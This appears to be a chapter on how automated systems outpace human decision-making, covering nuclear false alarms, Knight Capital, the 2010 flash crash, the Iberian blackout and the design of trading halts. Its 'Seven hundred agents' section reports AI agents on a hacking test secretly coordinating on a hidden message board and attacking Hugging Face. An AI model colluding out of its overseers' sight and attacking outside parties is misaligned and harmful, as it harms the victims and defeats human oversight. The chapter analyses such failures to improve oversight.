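| Time to decide | About 3 min 40 s after the captain heard of the threat | About 1 min |
| Source of the false identification | Crew members | Software |
| What the crew trusted | Spoken reports | The software's classification |
| What might have revealed the error | Altitude on a nearby console | A brief wait, or data from other units |

The ship's crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their computer more, while the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less. Both crews needed evidence from a second source, but they either did not look at it or could not get it. Asking whether people or machines are better at identifying aircraft overlooks that need.

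The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment, better links between air defence systems and more operator control. More control could lead to deaths in a mass missile attack, when a crew might have no time to approve each shot. An army could instead allow automatic fire only during such an attack and in airspace closed to friendly aircraft. Someone would still have to decide when those conditions applied, but could often do so before the first missile appeared.

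### Minutes of nuclear warning

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. A leader has much less time to decide if the plan is launch under attack, which means launching land-based missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them. The calculation below uses rounded assumptions.

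| | Distant silo | Nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 12 min |
| Detect and confirm the attack | 8 min | 8 min |
| Reach and brief the leader | 4 min | 4 min |
| Send the order and launch | 10 min | 10 min |
| Left for the decision | 8 min | None; 10 min short |

Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. The time varies with the attack's route, the number of sensors and how quickly officials can find the president, but most published estimates for a long-range attack are also in minutes.

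False alarms have used up some of those minutes. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data simulating one had entered the live system. Missile crews went on alert and fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and recognised the alarm as false within minutes.

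On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed an attack. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false reports.

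Petrov did not have the authority to launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can show that he alone prevented a war. But a rule that treated the satellite warning as sufficient would have failed. Petrov used a fact about wars that the satellite did not measure. The two cases are weak evidence of how reliable such judgement is, because if people had believed a false alarm and launched, few historians might have survived to record it.

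Independent sensors can make it much easier to tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose a system detects every real attack and raises one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 2,700 is real. Suppose a separate radar would wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 1,000. If the radar also detects an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 27%, so the alarm is still more likely to be false.

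The same evidence is more convincing in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. If the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, a single alarm has about a 27% chance of being real, and confirmation by a second sensor raises this to 99.7%. The calculation assumes that no single fault could produce false alarms from both sensors. An error in the software that combines their data could do this, just as test data misled several command posts at once in 1979.

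AI could speed up some of this analysis. But Johnson argues, in an article for the Washington think tank CSIS, that AI predictions tend to get worse where data are scarce, as they are for nuclear war. Developers would have to rely on simulations of how leaders might behave. Johnson also warns that false positives in unfamiliar conditions could cause unintended escalation. This concern is stronger for predicting an enemy's intentions than for detecting a missile, because sensors have recorded many test launches.

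The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, sometimes known as "Dead Hand", that delegated part of the decision in advance. By most accounts, leaders could activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a bunker could order a retaliatory launch. Such a system might give leaders more time, because they would not have to launch on an uncertain warning to ensure retaliation. But it would also depend on conditions that nobody could test in a real nuclear war.

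### Promises of human control

Several nuclear-armed states have said that people will remain in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable declaration by then. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control, which several nuclear-armed states opposed. As of late 2026, no treaty makes these commitments binding or lets inspectors check them.

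The 2022 commitment is broader than the statement by Biden and Xi. It covers information that shapes the decision, which could include missile warnings, while the statement covers only the decision itself. A promise to keep a person in the loop also does not give that person more time. A president who had six minutes to approve a response proposed by software would satisfy the statement, even if the approval was nominal.

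Faster analysis can give a leader a few more minutes to decide. If software cut confirmation from eight minutes to four in the example above, the leader would have 12 minutes instead of eight after a launch from a distant silo. The submarine attack would still leave no time. Some of the delay in getting independent evidence would also remain, because a distant radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

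In *The Button* (2020), William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and Tom Collina argue for dropping the plan to launch under attack, which would extend the deadline for a decision. A country with missile submarines at sea could wait until it knew whether warheads had landed, and then take hours or days to respond. Submarines provide the protection described in the earlier model of a race, where the slower side had less reason to hurry if it could survive losing the first round. Under US guidance issued in 2013, the Pentagon was to reduce the role of launch under attack but keep the ability to do it.

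Defenders of launching under attack reply that giving up the option could make an attack on land-based missiles more tempting, and that an attack might also kill the leaders or cut their links with the submarines. The danger of losing contact is serious, because waiting is useful only if somebody can still give an order afterwards. A government would need well-protected communications and clear rules for who takes over. It can work on these for years, but if it plans to launch under attack, it has only minutes to recognise a false alarm. A country that drops such plans gains more time to check a warning even if its rival does not do the same, although it would still be exposed to the rival's false alarms.

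## When automated systems set each other off

A rival's false alarm is dangerous because it can create an emergency for the other side. Automated systems can affect one another in the same way within seconds, because one program's output, such as a price, becomes another program's input. Even if every program works exactly as its designers intended, together they can produce a result that nobody chose.

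Whether a disturbance grows depends on its gain, which is its size after one round divided by its size before. A disturbance of 8 units shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1 if the gain is 0.5, and grows to 16, then 32, then 64 if the gain is 2.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes a harmless example that the biologist Michael Eisen found in 2011. Two booksellers offered the same textbook on Amazon. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second's program then set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Multiplying these gives a gain of about 1.27, so both prices rose by about 27% a day until one reached $23.7 million. From a starting price of $100, that would take about 52 days, so the sellers had weeks to notice.

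### How far a disturbance gets before anyone responds

If a disturbance grows by the same factor in every round, its size after time t is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d),

where x0 is its size at the start and d is the time it takes to double. For the textbook, d was about 2.9 days.

Suppose a fault in a trading system has cost $1,000 by the time its first sign appears, and the loss keeps doubling until somebody stops it.

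| Doubling time | Loss after 2½ minutes | Loss after 5 minutes | Time until the loss reaches $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | $5,700 | $32,000 | About 10 min |
| 20 seconds | $181,000 | $33 million | About 3 min 20 s |

If a loss doubles every 20 seconds instead of every 60, a person who takes five minutes to respond loses about 1,000 times as much. Responding in half the time saves $26,000 in the slower case and nearly all of the $33 million in the faster one. The formula describes only the early part of a runaway, because growth stops when something runs out. A loss that doubled every 20 seconds would pass $1 trillion in ten minutes, long after the firm had run out of money.

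Many faults do harm at a steady rate instead. Then

loss = rate × time to detect and stop.

Here, responding in half the time halves the loss, however fast the system runs.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of this kind of steady fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

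Knight used a program to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a running count of the shares traded to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

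In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server with the switch on, and the server started Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders.

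From 212 customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The average loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute.

Knight would have lost about $50 million at that average rate if it had stopped the program after five minutes. The actual rate varied, though, and Knight's staff probably increased it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. If orders were arriving evenly across the servers, the share of orders affected would have risen from one in eight to all.

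Knight had a warning well before it lost any money. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the order program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". That left 89 minutes to act before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, senior staff quickly saw large positions building up in one account, but they took much longer to understand them, and the program kept trading in the meantime. The account also held positions from other sources, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when volume was high. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They could have disconnected this system without knowing what was wrong with it.

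The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended the episode with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold. If these had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit in under a second. No person could have reacted in time to hold Knight to its limit, but people had more than two hours after the first email to prevent most of the loss.

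Knight's orders did affect other traders. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. But the faulty server would have kept sending orders whatever anyone else did, so this was one machine repeating a mistake. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

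### The flash crash of 2010

Two years earlier, trading programs had reacted to one another on a much larger scale. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already fallen by more than 4% dropped another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces its summary.

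Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets that day, and many buyers had withdrawn. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

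The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time. The new program took 20 minutes. It sold this quickly because of the instructions the company chose, not because of any deadline in the market.

The program in effect treated high trading volume as a sign of many buyers. It sold many of its contracts to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. These traders soon resold the contracts, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, so the company's program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

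A rough calculation shows when this loop would sustain itself. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k more times within the minute, making 1 + k trades. The program then sells 9% as many contracts in the next minute, so each contract sold leads to 0.09 × (1 + k) more sales by the program. If k is 5, this gain is 0.54 and the effect fades, but if k is 15, it is 1.44 and selling accelerates. The published totals don't give k directly, but in one 14-second period high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

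| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The company's program starts selling; the value of waiting offers to buy E-minis is already down 55% since early morning |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They pass contracts back and forth, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
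| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The company's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

Traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms' programs there stopped automatically because prices had moved past a set limit, and staff had to consider whether their data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether a disaster had occurred that they had not heard about. Some firms traded by hand, but only in a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

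Each firm's pause gave its own staff time to think, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. The only quotes left for some orders were placeholders that nobody expected to use, so some shares traded at one cent or $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

A five-second pause is too short for a person to assess a market. FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, explains that the pause lets traders submit new orders to match the stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level) already waiting. The pause probably helped by letting buyers' orders collect while the selling loop was stopped. Prices stabilised straight afterwards, which fits this explanation, but we can't tell from one crash what would have happened without the pause.

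The cause of the crash is still in dispute. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, head of the market data firm Nanex, calls the mutual fund's program a red herring. The official figures partly support him. Before the pause, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while all sellers combined, excluding those just trading in and out, sold more than 80,000. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so nearly three times as fast, in about five and a half minutes, while prices were rising. Heavy selling therefore wasn't enough to bring the market down once buyers had returned.

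High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade over four days. They concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, partly by taking the last few contracts available at a price just before the price moved. The official narrative drew on an early version of this work, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

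In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much they affected the market on 6 May remains uncertain. The explanations for the crash are partly compatible, since a market short of buyers could have been vulnerable to all of these sellers at once.

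### Faster price jumps, and crises with AI

The worst part of the flash crash lasted about four and a half minutes, long enough for people to watch it happen. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for shorter events. They counted a crash if a share price fell at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and counted upward spikes in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes in US markets between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day.

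The pattern of these events changed when they lasted around a second or less. Johnson and colleagues, who included Hunsader, suggested that people no longer take part at this speed, leaving programs to react only to each other. The events happened too fast for anyone to step in, but it is less clear that programs set each other off. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon traced such events largely to a type of order that takes the available offers on an exchange very quickly, even at worse prices. One large order of this kind can make the price jump without a chain reaction.

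A price jump that lasts a second may do little harm if prices return to normal. Central banks worry more about many firms selling for hours or days. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025) that firms using similar AI models or data could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. Models might also learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. In 2024, the European Central Bank had raised a similar concern about herding, particularly if many firms relied on a few suppliers.

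These are warnings about what could happen. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's financial conduct regulator, 75% of firms used AI, but only 2% of the reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That share may have risen since. Central banks also expect benefits, because software that processes information better could keep prices closer to what assets are worth.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada explain how AI could have both effects. Firms in a crisis are in much the same position as the two bank depositors in the earlier game. AI systems that expect other firms to keep lending and buying can buy at once and calm the market, while those that expect a rush to sell will join it. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to smooth out small disturbances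 but make serious crises more intense, and think a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

Danielsson and Uthemann's reasoning about incentives is plausible, but their timescale is a forecast. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was very fast without AI agents making the decisions, so the speed of a future crisis would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Payment systems and market hours also limit how quickly money can move. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks prepare emergency lending that starts automatically when preset conditions are met. This would avoid waiting for a committee, but badly chosen conditions could result in loans to the wrong firms.

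### The Iberian blackout

Protective equipment that follows fixed rules can also produce a runaway, without trading programs or AI. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity grid operators. A panel of 49 experts, led by people from two unaffected grid operators, investigated the cause.

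The problem was excessive voltage. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long power line carrying little current supplies more reactive power than it absorbs, which tends to raise the voltage.

Generators have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage passes a limit, to prevent damage to the equipment. In Spain, some of the generators that disconnected had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Without them, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected, until the grid collapsed.

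The times below come from the panel's presentations, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) and *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), except the last, which comes from the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

| Time | Seconds since the first disconnection | Event |
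|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
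| 12:33:24 | 27 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |
| 12:33:30 | 33 | Voltage in Spain and Portugal reaches zero |

By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation, including an estimated 525 MW outside the three main events. The total loss was roughly a tenth of Spain's demand at the time, which Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts at 25,638 MW. The second main event came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about one second later.

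Nineteen seconds is well short of the 49 that operators in industrial plants need for an average alarm. An automatic defence cut off customers to balance the lost generation, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers leaves lines carrying less power, which tends to push the voltage up.

Even the official scale for grading incidents did not suit events this fast. In Spain the voltage stayed more than 10% above its normal level for 16 seconds. This didn't count as a voltage violation because the scale requires more than 30 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

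People had much longer to make the decisions that left the grid exposed. On the evening of 27 April, a generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run the next day became unavailable. Another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, checked the system and decided that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30, two hours before the blackout, but stayed within the permitted range.

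Then power and voltage on the grid began to swing up and down. Modern Power Systems reports two periods of these oscillations, from 12:03 to 12:07 and from 12:19 to 12:21. The Spanish and French operators connected extra lines and reduced the flow of power between the two countries. This was the correct response and it stopped the oscillations, but it also raised the voltage, which helped to create another problem.

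Red Eléctrica could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had disconnected some of them when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch on the rest by hand. ENTSO-E found that the voltage rose too fast for them to do so in time.

The limits people had set in advance also left little room for error. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal allowed 420. The first transformer disconnected with only 417.9 kilovolts on the grid side. Voltage on the generators' side may have been higher, but the panel found that many protective settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

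Those involved disagree about who was responsible for the blackout. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica blamed one group of generators for disconnecting wrongly and another for failing to control voltage as the rules required. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the government also found poor planning and too little capacity to control voltage. ENTSO-E's panel was not asked to assign liability and found no single cause.

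The blackout supports the claim that automatic systems can act faster than people can respond, but it doesn't show that Spain had automated too much. Many wind and solar plants were operating in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and operators were switching the reactors by hand. Faster automatic voltage control might have stopped the rise before the first generator disconnected, and both the panel and Red Eléctrica recommended more of it.

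### Escalation between armed forces

Two armed forces can form the same kind of loop by responding to each other's attacks. If each side always responds with 20% more force than it has just suffered, the tenth response is about six times as large as the first attack. Diplomats have ten days to step in before that point if commanders take a day over each response, but ten minutes at most if automated weapons respond within a minute.

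*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Players played governments in an imagined conflict in East Asia where both sides had many autonomous weapons. They could choose how much these weapons did without approval, and some changed the settings to show resolve. Wong and colleagues reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

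The wargame showed one way such a conflict could escalate, but not how likely that is. The weapons were imaginary, so the people running the game had to decide how the weapons would behave. The players faced no real losses, and a single game offers no comparison with the same crisis fought without autonomous weapons. The finding about settings may be more useful than the one about speed. A government that gives weapons more freedom to look determined also loses some of its ability to stop them, and the other side may not be able to tell this signal from preparation for an attack.

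A real crisis can also have a gain below one. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned US surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. Restraint was easier because the drone had no crew, and he had hours to change his mind. An automated system might have accounted for the same facts, but only if someone had written a rule for them beforehand.

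There is no well-documented case of two countries' automated weapons escalating a conflict by themselves. Concern that this could happen rests on reasoning and on comparisons with markets. One important difference is that an exchange can pause all its traders at once and cancel their trades afterwards, while no authority can pause two armies or undo their attacks.

### Seven hundred agents

AI agents can affect one another through written messages as well as prices or voltages. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult test of hacking skills, and they were supposed to work independently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts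 AI models and data.

One agent's message became another's instructions, so the group could grow without anyone at OpenAI adding to it. The totals do not give a doubling time, so it is hard to say how fast it grew. If it had started with one agent and doubled every hour, it would have reached 1,200 in a little over ten hours. The agents also assigned jobs and developed management rules, so the group was more like an organisation than a loop in which each round only amplifies the last.

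Nobody could have read the messages as they appeared. Reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person 194 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. According to Axios, an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days reconstructing what had happened.

People were also slow to work out who was responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Machine speed may explain why nobody followed the agents' conversation live, but it does not explain why OpenAI took another week after the agents had finished. Like Knight's staff with their 97 emails, OpenAI had more time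 to notice than the machines' speed suggests.

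## Ways to give people time to decide

Knight's staff and OpenAI had time to act and didn't use it. When people do have too little time, an organisation can stop the process, remove the reward for being fast, or give its reviewers fewer, better-prepared decisions. Exchanges have tried the first two for decades. Most proposals for helping the reviewers of AI systems are new and untested.

### Halting a whole market

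US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the current limits.

| Fall in the index | Halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | At least 15 minutes |
| 13% | At least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Rest of the day |

Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. Traders can submit certain kinds of orders during a halt, and the exchange reopens with an auction that matches those orders at a single price. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to read the news, check their systems and look for buyers.

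The exchanges needed several attempts to arrive at these limits, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing that the SEC (2021) published. They introduced the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. The only halts before 2020 came on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for 30 minutes when the Dow was down 4.54%. It then resumed for 24 minutes before a further fall closed the market for the day. Many thought the limits had been too low and too close together, which may have encouraged people to sell before the market reached the second one. The exchanges raised the first limit to 10% in 1998, but this was too high to halt trading during the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%.

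The 7% limit took effect a few years later and halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A group of exchanges and industry advisers found that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. Traders' quoted prices became steadier afterwards, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. At the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, staff still had to stop futures trading by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call, and did so about a minute late.

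The group was partly judging its own rules, and it couldn't see how the same days would have gone without halts. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the limit in March 2020, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions.

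A circuit breaker can also cause the selling it is meant to prevent. When the index is just above a limit that would close the market, anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to sell at once. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become much more volatile as a halt approaches, and reports the same pattern in US data. But sharply falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the circuit breaker adds.

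On 1 January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if its main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January it hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after opening, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule the next day.

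Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second records of Chinese index futures in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a circuit-breaker limit. They found no such pattern in an earlier period when the index fell steeply but had no circuit breaker. Demand to trade rose near the limit, but the supply of offers did not. Ordinary volatility did not rise, however. The circuit breaker lasted only four trading days, so the result rests on very few events.

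The Chinese design repeated the main fault of 1997 by setting its two thresholds too close together. After the first halt, the market needed to fall only two more percentage points to close for the day, compared with 13 in the United States. Chen also thinks that more volatile markets need wider limits, because ordinary news will otherwise trigger them.

Limits on the price of a single share may have the opposite of the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading calmed down near such limits. But two safeguards can interfere with each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that in a small group of Chinese shares, the pull of the upper price limit grew sixfold when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

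Trading halts might work better if they were triggered by something other than the size of a price fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that a limit based on volatility would reduce the magnet effect. Chen proposes that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Both ideas might prevent needless halts, but a rule that requires regulators to judge whether trading is disorderly would be slower to apply and harder for traders to predict.

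### Halting one share at a time

US exchanges also pause trading in an individual share for five minutes when its price rises or falls too far from a recent average. The rest of the market keeps trading. CertFuel, an exam-preparation site, gives the limits as 5%, 10% or 20%, or 15 cents for some cheap shares.

Share prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price in line by comparing it with the prices of the shares inside it, but some of those shares had paused or not yet opened. A pause that gave people time to think about one share also removed information they needed to price another, and some funds fell far below the value of what they held.

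### Limits inside a firm

A firm can stop its own program much sooner than an exchange can stop a market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks use thresholds that each firm chooses, and must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition.

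Suppose a firm sets a loss cap of $30 million, and a faulty program loses $10 million a minute, roughly Knight's average rate. The cap stops the program after

$30 million / $10 million per minute = 3 minutes.

Nobody has to understand the fault in those three minutes.

The firm also has to measure its losses quickly. If its figures are 30 seconds old, the steady loss reaches $35 million before the program stops, and a loss that doubles every 20 seconds grows from $30 million to about $85 million. With a runaway program, limiting the number of orders or the size of the position is safer, since a program usually builds up a position before it loses much money on it.

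A lower loss cap reduces the damage from a fault but stops more programs that are working properly. If ordinary trading loses $30 million or more on one day in 500, a $30 million cap will cause a false stop about once every two years. A $10 million cap might cause one every month. Staff who see many false stops will want to raise the cap or bypass it.

Limits fail when people can easily dismiss them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the trader could override a pop-up of warnings without scrolling down to read them all, and that no control rejected the whole order.

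An off switch leaves the decision to a person but makes it quick to carry out. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. The switch saves little time if staff must first diagnose the fault or find a manager. Firms can reduce these delays by naming the people who may use the switch without permission and setting a simple condition for using it, such as a position twice its limit that nobody can explain within a minute.

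Stopping can also cause harm. A firm that has bought shares but not yet sold the matching futures will lose money if the share price falls. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave records in two places. Engineers therefore have to design a safe state for the system to stop in and test whether the system reaches it.

### Removing the reward for speed

Trading halts stop the race to trade at out-of-date prices only while they last. Budish and colleagues proposed ending the race with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and matches them all at one price. Traders in the same batch then compete on price rather than on whose order came first.

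Suppose each batch lasts 100 milliseconds and one trader is 10 microseconds faster than another. The faster trader gets an order in first only if the news breaks in the last 10 microseconds in which an order can still make the batch. The chance of this is

10 microseconds / 100,000 microseconds = 1 in 10,000.

With continuous trading, the faster trader would win every time. The drawback of batching is that everybody has to wait for the batch to close, and prices in other markets may move in the meantime.

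The estimate by Aquilina and colleagues that trading would be 17% cheaper without races suggests what batch auctions might achieve, but it was not measured on an exchange that had adopted them. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions at intervals of seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. Batch auctions are therefore practical on a large exchange, but the people who run one may not find them attractive.

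Some exchanges have tried deliberately delaying orders. IEX, a US exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. During that time it can update the prices of certain waiting orders, so fast traders can't trade against them at outdated prices. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds, but exempted orders placed to wait for a later match.

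Researchers disagree about how the delay on Canada's Alpha exchange affected trading costs. Haoming Chen and colleagues, in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), found that it helped fast traders on Alpha avoid unprofitable trades and raised costs on other exchanges. Lisa Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada, in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence that it changed costs across the whole market. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's own effect harder to measure.

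These delays reduce the reward for buying faster machines, but they are too short for a person to decide anything. A longer delay can give people that time. A typical US mutual fund accepts orders all day but prices them once, after the market closes, so an investor gains nothing by ordering at 10 a.m. instead of 3 p.m. and can spend those five hours thinking. The drawback is that the investor can't be sure of the price when placing the order.

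### Fewer decisions for each reviewer

An exchange can impose a delay on every trader, but an organisation reviewing an AI system's decisions can usually control only its own workload. The simplest way to reduce that workload is to require approval only for actions that people can't undo. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of "action gating", in which an agent needs explicit verification before a consequential step. They also recommend clear limits on what the agent may do alone.

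Suppose an AI agent takes 200 actions a day and its user has 20 minutes to supervise it. If the user has to approve every action, each gets six seconds. If only four are irreversible and the user reviews just those, each gets five minutes.

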